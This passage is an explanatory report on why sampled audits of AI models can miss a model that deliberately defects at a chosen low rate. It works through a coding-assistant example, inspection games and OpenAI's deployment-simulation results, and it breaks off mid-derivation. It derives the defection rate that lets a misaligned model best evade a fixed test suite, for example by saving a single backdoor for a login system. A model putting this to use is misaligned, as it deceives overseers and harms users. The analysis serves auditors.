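# Why sampled audits fail against a model that defects at a deliberately chosen low rate

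## Sampled audits and the party that chooses how to behave

A sampled audit checks a random sample of a system's actions instead of all of them. AI developers depend on such audits because nobody can read everything that a widely used model produces. They infer from the sample how the model behaves in general, much as a factory inspector judges a shipment from a few crates. This inference becomes unreliable when the model has aims that its overseers would reject and understands how the audit works. Such a model can misbehave so rarely that the sample will probably include no misbehavior, and still do real damage over a long period of use.

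### The coding assistant

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a case simple enough to calculate with. A company has developed a highly capable coding assistant that works largely on its own. It hopes to offer the assistant to the public, use it on confidential government work and have it help train later AI systems, so a security hole in its code could do great harm. On each task, the assistant either writes secure code or plants a vulnerability on purpose. Before release, the company runs it on 1,000 tests. If the testers find even one planted flaw, the company does not release the assistant. Otherwise, the company releases it and it handles 10,000 real tasks. The company starts from even odds that the assistant is misaligned, meaning here that it would prefer to plant flaws once in use.

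An *action* is one unit of the model's work that an auditor could check. Here it is a completed coding task; for a chatbot it would be a reply. A *defection* is an action in which the model deliberately does what its overseers forbid, in this case planting a vulnerability. A vulnerability introduced through lack of skill is an error, not a defection, though it may harm users just as much. The *defection rate*, p, is the probability that any given action is a defection. At a rate of 1%, the assistant would plant about 100 flaws over its 10,000 real tasks.

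The 1,000 tests are the sampled audit, and their number is the *sample size*, n. The *detection probability* is the chance that the audit finds at least one defection, and the *pass probability* is the chance that it finds none. If the assistant decides independently on each task, it passes each test with probability 1 − p, so the pass probability is (1 − p)ⁿ and the detection probability is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a defection rate of 1% and 1,000 tests, the pass probability is about 1 in 23,000.

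This arithmetic assumes an idealised case in which the testers recognise a planted flaw whenever they examine one and the assistant cannot tell a test from a real task. Kovařík and colleagues later relax both assumptions. The second matters a great deal, because a model that can recognise tests only has to behave well in them.

### Before release and during use

The company can audit the assistant both before and after release. Before release, it runs a fixed number of tests, here 1,000. One finding keeps the assistant off the market, and flaws in test code never reach a user. After release, reviewers can read a random fraction of the logged work, called the *audit share*, a. One finding then stops the use of the assistant. With an audit share of 1%, reviewers would read about 100 of the 10,000 real tasks.

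When the audit happens before release, the company's exposure depends on whether the assistant passes. Reviewers who audit during use may well catch the assistant eventually, but any flaws it planted before then are already in somebody's software, so the amount of harm depends on how long it goes undetected. However, if these reviewers audit a constant share of tasks, they read more tasks the more the assistant works, whereas a test suite ends after 1,000 tasks however long the assistant stays in service.

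The assistant's incentives also differ between tests and real work. A model that cares only about real use gains nothing by planting a flaw in a test and risks exposure, so it does this only because it can't tell tests from real work. When the work is real, the flaw does what the model wants at once, whether or not a reviewer later opens that file.

### Faults that happen and violations that somebody chooses

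Suppose the company argues that a misaligned assistant would surely plant a flaw in at least one task in a hundred, so an assistant that passed 1,000 tests without one is almost certainly safe. Kovařík and colleagues work through this argument and call it naïve. The statistics are sound. If a misaligned assistant planted flaws at a fixed rate of 1%, the clean result would move the odds of misalignment from even to less than 1 in 20,000. But the company only assumed that rate, and a misaligned assistant could choose a lower one.

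The machinery determines the rate of a random fault. A soldering machine that spoils one joint in a hundred will do so whether the inspector looks at ten joints or ten thousand, so an inspector who wants more assurance can take a bigger sample. A *strategic defector*, a model that chooses its defection rate to serve its own aims and knows how its overseers audit it, can adjust its rate to the sample size. At one task in 10,000, the assistant has about a 90% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, and it plants one flaw on average over its 10,000 real tasks. If the company doubles the number of tests, the assistant can halve its rate and pass just as often. The extra tests still help, because halving the rate halves the number of flaws. The best rate for the defector depends on the number of tests and on its aims.

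The formula for the detection probability applies to a defecting model just as it does to a soldering machine, but the auditor has no basis for assuming a convenient value of p, because the model chooses p.

In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) define an inspection game as a mathematical model of a situation in which an inspectorate verifies that another party keeps to certain rules. The other party may have an interest in breaking the rules, and the inspectorate can check only partially. They exclude quality control and the prevention of random accidents because no adversary acts strategically in those cases. Game theorists developed the field in the 1960s for arms control, and the inspection of nuclear material became its most elaborate application. In *Chapter 51 Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) present the general inspection problem as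 an extension of statistical hypothesis testing, in which an observer decides from imperfect data whether to accept that all is well.

The distinction is less clear in practice than in the definition. Avenhaus and Krieger note that reliability engineers sometimes assume equipment will fail in the most disastrous way available, and then choose their inspections as if against an opponent. These engineers don't believe the equipment is malicious, and an AI auditor can likewise plan for the worst defection rate without believing that this particular model is hostile.

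Financial auditors similarly distinguish error from fraud. *Auditing Standard ASA 240* (2025), issued by Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB), is based on a revised international standard and applies to reporting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. It separates fraud from error by intent. It states that auditors are more likely to miss a material misstatement when it results from fraud than when it results from error, and that procedures effective against error may not work against fraud. It also requires auditors to build some unpredictability into their procedures, because people who know the usual ones are better placed to conceal fraud. Its suggestions include making unannounced visits and changing the sampling method.

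Unpredictable checks help much less against a violator who spreads a few violations thinly over everything than against one who hides them where the auditor never looks. The coding company already picks its checks at random, and an assistant that defects once in 10,000 tasks does not need to know which tasks were picked. An older British standard, the Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 240 (Revised June 2016) (Updated January 2020)* (2020), comes closer to this problem by listing the frequency and extent of manipulation among the factors that detection depends on.

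An adversary can choose where to defect as well as how often. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham discuss cryptographic protocols, which involve perhaps two to five messages and ought to be easy to get right. Yet researchers kept finding bugs in well-known protocols years after publication, which Anderson and Needham blame on an opponent who can alter messages at will. In effect, the designer has to cope with a computer that goes wrong "at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier, in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts this with "Murphy's computer", which suffers random errors. If the coding assistant's flaws were random, they would fall on trivial scripts and login systems alike, and an average would be a fair guide to the damage, but a defector with one flaw to plant could save it for the login system.

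Kovařík and colleagues require only that a system behave as if it reasoned strategically, so the model need not be conscious or scheme the way a person does. One of their examples is weeds. Farmers who pull up whatever looks like a weed leave behind the weeds that look like the crop, and after enough generations the field is full of them. Trainers who keep removing only the misbehaviour they can see can likewise select for a model whose misbehaviour is hard to detect.

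A model can defect at a chosen low rate only if it can control how often it acts. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) reports that frontier models can act at a stated low rate fairly accurately when asked. The models did this because the experimenters told them to, so the result is not evidence that they intend to defect.

### Four notions from game theory

Once the model can choose how to behave, the auditor's problem belongs partly to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyses a small example, ticket inspection on Munich's public transport, where a passenger either buys a ticket or rides without one and the operator either checks that passenger or does not. Suppose, for illustration, that the fare is 3 euros, the fine is 60 euros and checking one passenger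 costs 6 euros.

A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one of the parties. The passenger's payoff is −3 with a ticket; without one, it is −60 if an inspector comes and 0 otherwise. The operator's payoff is the fare or fine it collects, less the cost of any check. In the simplest version of the coding case, the misaligned assistant gets 0 if the company never releases it, and 1 for each flaw it plants after release. A payoff summarises what the party's behaviour tends to bring about, and need not represent money or a feeling.

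A *best response* is the choice that gives a party its highest payoff against a particular choice by the other. The passenger's best response is to ride free if the operator checks nobody, and to buy a ticket if it checks everybody. But if everybody buys a ticket, the operator's best response is to stop checking, since each check costs 6 euros and brings in nothing, and then the passengers stop paying. Whatever fixed choices the two make, one of them would gain by switching. In the coding case, the company has fixed its plan of 1,000 tests, so only the assistant still has a choice to make. Its best response is the defection rate that gives it the highest payoff against that plan.

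A *randomised strategy*, which game theorists usually call a mixed strategy, assigns a probability to each option and leaves the choice to chance. For example, the operator might check each passenger with probability 1 in 20. A defection rate strictly between 0 and 1 is also a randomised strategy, and so is an auditor's random choice of which log entries to read. Avenhaus and Krieger explain that randomising is attractive because the other side can know the probabilities and still be unable to predict what will happen this time.

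An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither party can gain by changing its own strategy alone. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many options has at least one, provided the parties may randomise. In the equilibrium for the figures above, the operator checks one passenger in 20 and one passenger in 10 rides free. The expected fine is 60 ÷ 20 = 3 euros, exactly the fare, so a passenger does no better by cheating than by paying. Fines also just cover the cost of the checks. Some cheating remains because an operator facing none would have no reason to pay for inspectors.

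The calculation assumes that each party knows the other's payoffs, which is reasonable for fares and fines but much less so for an auditor who does not know a model's payoffs. It also assumes that checks are random. In 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost, although the fares, fines and frequency of checks roughly matched the equilibrium. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could start work.

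## What a sample with no findings rules out

Suppose the coding company runs its 1,000 tests and finds no planted flaw. The assistant may be harmless, or it may defect so rarely that the tests missed it, and the company can't tell which from this result. The result does make high defection rates implausible, and the company can calculate the approximate rate above which this holds.

### The rule of three

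The pass probability, (1 − p)ⁿ, shrinks as the defection rate rises. The company can therefore pick a value that it considers too small to take seriously, conventionally 5%, and solve for the rate that produces it:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This rate is the 95% upper bound, because an assistant with any higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, so the equation reduces to np ≈ 3 and the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

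The rule is familiar in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications. A surgeon who has never cut a bile duct in 100 operations should still allow for a risk of up to 3%. The paper credits the formula to Hanley, who had discussed such cases with Lippman-Hand in 1983. It advises using the rule for samples larger than 30. At 30, the rule gives 10% and the exact bound is 9.5%, so the rule is slightly cautious.

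For 1,000 clean audits the bound is 0.3%. A widely used model might take ten million actions, and 0.3% of those is 30,000 defections. The company would need about three million clean audits to lower the bound to one in a million. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes fewer extra audits, because it only increases the 3 in the formula to 4.6.

The 5% line is a convention, and nothing special happens there. Against 1,000 audits, the pass probability rises smoothly as the rate falls:

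| Defection rate | Chance of passing 1,000 audits | Expected defections in ten million actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 23,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.3% | 5% | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 1,000 |
| 0.001% | 99% | 100 |

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that 95% confidence in a bound means that if the true rate were above it, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below the bound. To calculate that probability, the company would have to say how likely it thought the various rates were before it ran the tests. It could use past records to do this for a soldering machine, but for a strategic defector it should give extra weight to rates that its test is too small to catch, because a defector that knew the sample size would choose one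 of those.

AI developers already use the same arithmetic. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had several OpenAI models write new replies in about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats. One bad reply in a sample of that size corresponds to a rate of 0.001%, but they note that the true rate must be about 0.003% for the sample to have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

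### No sample size covers every rate

If a model defects at rate p, the probability that n tests detect it is at most n × p, because the chance that at least one of n events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. The model can therefore keep its risk of detection below 1% by defecting at a rate of 0.01/n. That rate is one in 100,000 for 1,000 tests and one in 300 million for three million tests.

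For any defection rate above zero, a large enough sample has a 95% chance of detecting it. But the company fixes its tests before the assistant picks a rate, so however large the sample is, the assistant can pick a rate low enough to make detection arbitrarily unlikely.

A sample with no findings can still be useful if it rules out all but very low defection rates. An assistant that defects once in 300 million tasks will, on average, complete 300 million tasks before its first defection. That rate is hardly a threat if the defections are ordinary security holes, but it is still a threat if a single defection could be catastrophic or if an enormous number of copies are running.

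All these figures assume that reviewers recognise every defection they examine, and the bound is looser if they miss some.

### When the actions are already in the log

Suppose an auditor reviews finished work from a log of N actions, of which d are defections. The auditor draws n actions at random, without drawing any action twice. The first draw is clean with probability (N − d)/N. If it is, the second is clean with probability (N − d − 1)/(N − 1), and so on for all n draws. The pass probability is the product of these fractions.

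If a log of N actions contains a single defection, a random sample of n actions has a 1 − n/N chance of missing it. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the auditor must therefore check 95% of the log. No other way of drawing a random sample of the same size does better if the defection could be anywhere.

With several defections, each one escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N, and all d escape with probability of roughly (1 − n/N)ᵈ. If β is the chance of missing all of them that the auditor is willing to accept, the required number of checks is

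n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

For 10,000 actions, ten defections and a β of 0.05, the formula gives 2,589 checks. It gives 7,764 for two defections and only 296 for a hundred. For a given number of defections, the auditor must check the same share of the log however long the log is. Ten defections among ten million actions still require checking 26%, or about 2.6 million actions.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) use this formula to verify that states have not diverted nuclear material from peaceful use. The IAEA's *Safeguards Technical Manual* (1982) sets out the calculation in kilograms. To find d, inspectors divide the amount of material whose loss they want to detect by the average amount in one item, because a diverter who wants to falsify as few items as possible will take everything from each. In one worked example, a fuel plant holds 12,000 items containing 20 kg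 of uranium each, and the inspectors want to detect a loss of 1,500 kg. That loss would involve 75 items, so they check 470. In another, 360 items contain 0.375 kg of plutonium each, the inspectors want to detect a loss of 8 kg, and they check 48.

The manual treats the formula as an approximation that slightly overstates the number of checks needed. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, later found that the exact calculation saves at most three checks in any case relevant to safeguards. For the 10,000 actions above, it saves one.

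Inspectors using this approach don't have to guess how many items the adversary will falsify. They work out how many falsified items would add up to a loss that matters, then choose a sample large enough to detect that many. An AI auditor could do the same by working out how many defections would add up to intolerable harm. This works well if the harm builds up from many small acts. But if one back door in a login system is enough, the auditor has to read 9,500 of 10,000 actions to have a 95% chance of finding it.

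The manual also covers a diverter who spreads the theft over several categories of material. Suppose the inspectors have sized the sample in each category so that a theft of the full amount from that category alone would have a 5% chance of escaping detection. A diverter who takes half from each of two categories has about a 22% chance (the square root of 5%) of escaping in each, and so about a 5% chance of escaping in both. In the manual's example, three ways of splitting 1,500 kg among the plant's categories go undetected with probabilities between 4.3% and 4.9%. By the same reasoning, a coding assistant would gain nothing by dividing its flaws between trivial scripts and login code, provided the auditor had sized each sample to the harm that a flaw could do there.

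### Testing for very rare faults

The same limit applies to accidental software faults. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software for tasks such as aircraft control, where the accepted probability of failure may be one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. They start from the same formula, with inputs in place of tests and failures in place of defections. At that failure rate, engineers testing a single copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

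Butler and Finelli also consider whether engineers could show that a program is reliable enough by finding bugs, fixing them and extrapolating the improvement. Using bug data that earlier researchers had recorded for one program, they estimate that the last bug the engineers needed to remove would take about 340,000 years to appear.

The obstacle is the number of trials, not the passage of time. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system handled only one input a month and engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test would take 16 days. They doubt that real-time systems will ever meet such conditions, but AI developers come closer because they can run many tests in parallel. They may be able to afford three million test tasks, but Butler and Finelli add that someone must also determine whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.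 I would be surprised if checking took less work than running the tests when a coding assistant may deliberately disguise its flaws.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by calculating how long a program with a clean record can be expected to keep running. If an observer begins with no idea of the failure rate and sees the program run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). It therefore has an even chance of lasting another t₀ hours. For an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, the observer would need to have already seen a billion.

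After 1,000 clean tests of the coding assistant, the same formula gives it only a 9% chance of completing 10,000 real tasks without defecting. The company may reasonably be more optimistic, because the formula gives no special weight to the possibility that the assistant never defects.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by their earlier argument but rejected the fixed numerical limits that others had read into it. How low a rate testers can establish depends on the system and on the resources they have. Cheaper computing had made much larger simulated tests possible, so other doubts had become more important, such as whether the testers could trust the simulated environment and the procedure for judging outputs. Both doubts also apply to AI audits.

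### What earlier evidence can add

The company usually knows more about its model than the test results show. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that such knowledge is especially valuable when an event has never occurred, and warns against using a 95% upper bound as a cautious estimate in later decisions. A company that did so after 1,000 clean tests would plan for 30,000 defections in ten million actions, even if it had good reasons to expect none.

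This knowledge is hard to express without inventing precision. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below some figure. The method then uses whichever probability distribution consistent with that belief gives the least favourable conclusion.

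Suppose the company is 80% confident before testing that the assistant defects at most once in a million tasks, and it wants to be 95% confident that the rate is at most one in a thousand. In the least favourable case, the other 20% of the probability is on a rate just above one in a thousand, where a bad assistant has the best chance of passing. About 1,560 tests without a defection are then enough, compared with about 3,000 under the rule of three. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that fairly high prior confidence could reduce the testing of self-driving cars to a feasible amount.

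This method already allows for a defector that picks the rate above the bound that is least favorable to the auditor. Its weak point is the 80% starting figure. Had the company started at 95%, it would have needed no tests, so the source of that figure matters a great deal. Clean audits of earlier models support it only weakly if those audits were also too small to catch a low rate, because a careful defector would have produced the same record. Evidence that the assistant could not control its defection rate would be more useful, but the experiments in which frontier models acted at low rates on request suggest that it could.

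Changes to the system cause a further problem. *Safety Case Templates* requires the tested software to be the same version as the software in the claim, so testing would have to start again with each new model. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work that carries evidence over from one version to the next by assuming that the change was an improvement. It also describes staged deployment, in which operators limit the risk at first and expand use as safe operation accumulates, but it cites cases in which road testing cannot feasibly demonstrate the desired reliability.

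### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

OpenAI has measured how well large samples predict a model's behaviour in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details and cut each conversation off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply. Automated graders check these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use, and the share of replies that show each kind is the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results with the forecast. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026, about 700,000 of them from GPT-5.4.

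The forecasts were usually close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 6.7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might remove.

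Overall, the simulation did about as well as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. It was more useful where behaviour changed. Among categories of prohibited content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts.

The simulated conversations were also hard to recognise as tests. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of the simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real ones and at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations. A separate copy of the model classified the transcripts afterwards, so these figures measure how similar the transcripts look, not what the model believed as it replied. In its own written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an alignment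 test in 0.007% of simulated conversations and 0.018% of real ones.

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies would contain one example on average, and none 37% of the time. By the rule of three, 200,000 clean replies rule out only rates above about one in 67,000.

Williams and colleagues found no new kind of misbehaviour when they searched about 700,000 conversations from the GPT-5.4 traffic. They assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for as many as ten new kinds. This gave a threshold of 0.00286%, or one in 35,000. The less demanding rule of three, which applies when one sighting is enough, would have given about one in 233,000.

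Most of the behaviours in the study are fairly common habits. For example, graders found fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, and nothing in the study suggests that the model chose this rate to evade an audit. A model that defects strategically could choose a far lower rate. If it defected once per million replies, a sample of 700,000 replies would contain no defections about half the time, while ten million replies in real use would contain about ten defections.

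Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. It would have about a 10% chance of appearing. They suggest oversampling conversations in which misbehaviour is more likely, then correcting for the bias. They also warn that their graders often rely on the model's written reasoning to detect deception, so a model that kept its intentions out of that reasoning could defect more often than the graders' counts indicate.

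## The defection rate that pays best against a fixed number of tests

A very low defection rate helps a model pass an audit, but it also limits what the model gains by defecting. An assistant that plants one flaw in 300 million tasks will almost certainly pass 1,000 tests, but it will almost certainly plant no flaws in the next 10,000 real tasks either. An assistant that defects on every task fails the first test. The best rate for the model lies between these extremes, and Kovařík and colleagues calculate it for the coding assistant.

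### A rate fixed in advance

The naïve argument described earlier assumes that a misaligned assistant defects at a fixed rate of 1%. Each clean test then multiplies the odds of misalignment by 0.99, so about 69 clean tests halve the odds, and 1,000 take them from even to about 1 in 23,000. A misaligned assistant that passed all 1,000 tests would plant about 100 flaws, but this happens so rarely that the company should expect only about 0.004 flaws per release. If that is still too many, another 69 clean tests would halve the figure.

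The reassurance depends almost entirely on the assumed defection rate of 1%. If the company had assumed a fixed rate of 0.1%, the same 1,000 clean tests would have left a 27% probability of misalignment. At 0.01%, the probability would have been 48%, barely lower than before the tests.

### A rate that the model chooses

In their next version, Kovařík and colleagues let the assistant choose its defection rate, p. The assistant still can't tell tests from real tasks, and it remembers nothing from one task to the next, so it has to use the same p for tests and real tasks.

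As before, the assistant gets 1 for each flaw it plants after release and, for now, nothing otherwise. With n tests and M later uses, its expected payoff is the pass probability times the number of flaws it can expect to plant after release:

(1 − p)ⁿ × pM

Raising p increases one factor in this product, the number of flaws planted after release, and reduces the other, the chance of passing the tests. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, doubling p helps the assistant. It plants two flaws after release instead of one, and its chance of passing 1,000 tests falls only from 90% to 82%. At a rate of 1 in 100, doubling p hurts the assistant, because it would plant 200 flaws instead of 100 but its chance of passing would drop from 1 in 23,000 to about 1 in 600 million.

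To find where the bargain stops being worthwhile, differentiate the product with respect to p and set the result to zero. The constant M drops out:

(1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0

Dividing by (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ leaves 1 − p = np, so

p = 1/(n + 1)

With 1,000 tests, the best defection rate for the assistant is 1 in 1,001. At that rate it defects about once on average across the tests, and it has a 37% chance of not defecting in any of them. If it passes, it plants about 10 flaws in its 10,000 real tasks. Counting the 63% of cases in which the testers catch it and it plants nothing, the average is 3.7 flaws.

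Because M dropped out, the best rate does not depend on how long the assistant will stay in service. An assistant that expects ten million real tasks should choose the same 1 in 1,001 as one that expects 10,000, although it gains a thousand times as much if it passes.

The company's clean result now lowers the probability of misalignment only from 50% to 27% (odds of 0.37 to 1), and a misaligned assistant will plant about 10 flaws per release. The expected number of flaws per release is therefore 2.7, about 600 times the figure from the fixed-rate calculation, although the company ran the same tests and saw the same result.

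More encouragingly, Kovařík and colleagues also conclude that the tests have a good chance of exposing a misaligned assistant and that they restrain one that gets through. This assistant would gain by sabotaging every real task, but it does 99.9% of them properly because it can't tell real tasks from tests.

### What more tests achieve

If the company runs more tests, the assistant lowers its rate to match:

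| Tests | Best defection rate | Chance of passing | Flaws in 10,000 real tasks after passing | Average flaws, counting the times it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 101 | 37% | 99 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,001 | 37% | 10 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,001 | 37% | 1 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100,001 | 37% | 0.1 | 0.037 |

Running ten times as many tests cuts the harm about tenfold but barely changes the model's chance of passing. At the model's best defection rate, its chance of passing all n tests is (n/(n + 1))ⁿ. This is 50% for one test and 39% for ten, and it approaches 1/e, or about 36.8%, as n grows.

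Running more tests lowers the defection rate that pays best for a misaligned assistant, but it tells the company almost nothing further about whether the assistant is misaligned. The detection probability is 63% in every row, and a clean result leaves a 27% probability of misalignment however many tests the company runs. A manager who looked only at the detection probability might miss the drop in the defection rate and conclude that the last 99,000 tests were a waste of money.

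### Worst-case undetected harm

The last column of the table is a better target for an auditor than the detection probability. *Worst-case undetected harm* is the most harm that a defector can expect to do before its overseers catch it, over all the rates it could choose. For a fixed test suite with no findings allowed, and with every flaw equally harmful, it is the peak of the product above, which is very close to

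0.37 × M/n

flaws. For 1,000 tests and 10,000 uses this gives 3.7.

A defector can make the probability of detection as close to zero as it likes, but this need not be alarming if it does so by hardly ever defecting. An auditor can calculate the worst-case undetected harm without assuming a defection rate, because the calculation covers every rate, and the result is in units the company cares about.

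The highest average number of defections, about 3,700 in ten million uses, is much lower than the 30,000 that a company would plan for under the rule of three. An assistant with the rate behind the 30,000 figure, 0.3%, would pass 1,000 tests only 5% of the time, so on average it would commit about 1,500 defections. A rate of about 0.1% produces the highest average.

The company can also start with how much harm it would tolerate and use the formula to work out how many tests it needs. Keeping the worst case to a tenth of a flaw over 10,000 uses takes about 37,000 tests.

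Factory inspectors use a closely related measure called the average outgoing quality limit, which is the highest average share of defective items that can leave the plant under a given inspection plan. *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's statistics handbook, describes an inspector who takes 52 items from a large batch and accepts the batch if no more than three are defective. If the inspector rejects a batch, workers check every item in it and replace the defective ones. When 1% of incoming items are defective, the inspector accepts nearly every batch, but few defects leave the plant because few came in. When 12% are defective, the inspector rejects almost nine batches in ten, so only about 1.4% of outgoing items are defective. The outgoing share peaks at 3.7%, when 6% of incoming items are defective.

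The inspector calculates the peak because the incoming quality is unknown, and most suppliers will do better than that. A strategic defector would aim for the peak, whereas the supplier in this example isn't trying to deliver batches with exactly 6% defects.

The factory example also shows that tolerating a few defects in the sample can let more through. If the inspector rejected any batch with even one defect among the 52 items, the peak would be 0.7% instead of 3.7%. The coding company faces the same choice, because honest models make mistakes and a planted flaw can look like one. If it overlooks up to three flaws in 1,000 tests, the best defection rate for a misaligned assistant rises to about 1 in 340. At that rate, the assistant passes 66% of the time, and worst-case undetected harm rises from 3.7 flaws to about 19.

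### When proper work has a value of its own

So far a misaligned assistant has been indifferent between doing a real task properly and never reaching the market. Kovařík and colleagues allow for other preferences. Let u be the value to the assistant of one properly completed real task, measured in planted flaws. Its expected payoff becomes

(1 − p)ⁿ × [p + (1 − p)u] × M

and the best rate is

p = 1 − n/((n + 1)(1 − u))

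or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The rate reaches zero when u = 1/(n + 1). Against 1,000 tests, then, an assistant never defects if it values 1,001 properly completed tasks at least as much as one planted flaw. Any defection rate above zero puts the whole value of release at risk, and for this assistant the flaws are not worth it.

An assistant might have a positive u because being in use brings it influence or the prospect of better opportunities later. It might have a negative u if honest work in use harmed its aims, for example because the company was using its sound code to train a successor with different goals. The following figures apply the formula to 1,000 tests and 10,000 uses:

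| Value of a proper task, in planted flaws | Best defection rate | Chance of passing | Flaws after passing | Average flaws, counting the times it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 1 in 92 | 1 in 57,000 | 109 | 0.002 |
| −0.001 | 1 in 500 | 14% | 20 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 1 in 1,001 | 37% | 10 | 3.7 |
| 0.0005 | 1 in 2,000 | 61% | 5 | 3.0 |
| 0.001 or more | never defects | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Tiny changes in the assistant's preferences have large effects on its behavior. If it assigns a penalty of even a hundredth of a flaw to each task it does properly, it takes such large risks that the testers almost always catch it, whereas a bonus of a thousandth of a flaw makes it behave perfectly.

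*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, proves general versions of both results. In its main model, a misaligned system faces a number of tests and then one real task. Chen and colleagues assume that the system would rather stay unreleased than do the real task properly, which they regard as the worst case of misalignment. If the system gains R times as much by defecting on the real task as it loses by complying, it will never comply with probability above R/(R + 1), because it would then do better to stay unreleased. With R = 9, it complies at most 90% of the time, however many tests it faces. Its chance of passing is 13% with 10 tests and 0.2% with 50. Chen and colleagues prove that this chance falls with every added test and tends to zero.

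They also treat the opposite case, in which the misaligned system would rather comply in use than not be released. A finite number of tests is then enough to make it comply every time. If a defection is worth R times as much to the system as compliance, that number is R − 1, which agrees with the threshold of 1/(n + 1) above.

The steady 37% pass probability therefore holds only when u = 0, so it shouldn't be quoted as a general property of testing. With enough tests, a misaligned system with any other value of u either almost always fails or never defects. Since nobody knows a system's u to within a thousandth of a flaw, the company can't use this mathematical model to predict how often a misaligned assistant would pass.

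Worst-case undetected harm depends much less on what the assistant wants. An assistant with u = 0 cares only about how many flaws it plants, so it picks the rate that maximizes the average number. An assistant with any other u picks a different rate and plants fewer on average, as the last column of the table shows. The company can therefore plan for a worst-case average of 3.7 flaws without knowing u.

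However, the claim that a contented assistant never defects depends on every flaw being worth the same to it. Suppose u is 0.01, so the assistant never inserts ordinary flaws, but some tasks offer much more valuable ones. By the same algebra, it gains by defecting on any task where a flaw is worth more than (n + 1)u, which here is about ten ordinary flaws. It could write thousands of honest scripts and still put a back door in a login system. More tests raise this threshold, provided the suite contains login systems as often as real use does.

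### When one success is enough

In the model of Kovařík and colleagues, every flaw is worth the same to the assistant, but not all harm adds up this way. Anthropic calls threats diffuse if they become catastrophic only through repetition, as with deliberately poor research, and concentrated if an AI causes a catastrophe through only a few actions, such as copying its own weights out of the company's control. A defector that poses a concentrated threat may need to succeed only once.

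Kovařík and colleagues do not work through this case, but it takes only an elementary extension of their model. Suppose that the assistant gets a payoff of 1 if it defects at least once in its M real tasks, and that further defections add nothing. Its chance of success is the chance of passing n tests times the chance of at least one defection afterwards:

(1 − p)ⁿ × [1 − (1 − p)ᴹ]

Write q for 1 − p, the probability of complying on any one task. The expression becomes qⁿ − qⁿ⁺ᴹ. Setting its derivative to zero gives nqⁿ⁻¹ = (n + M)qⁿ⁺ᴹ⁻¹, and therefore

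qᴹ = n/(n + M)

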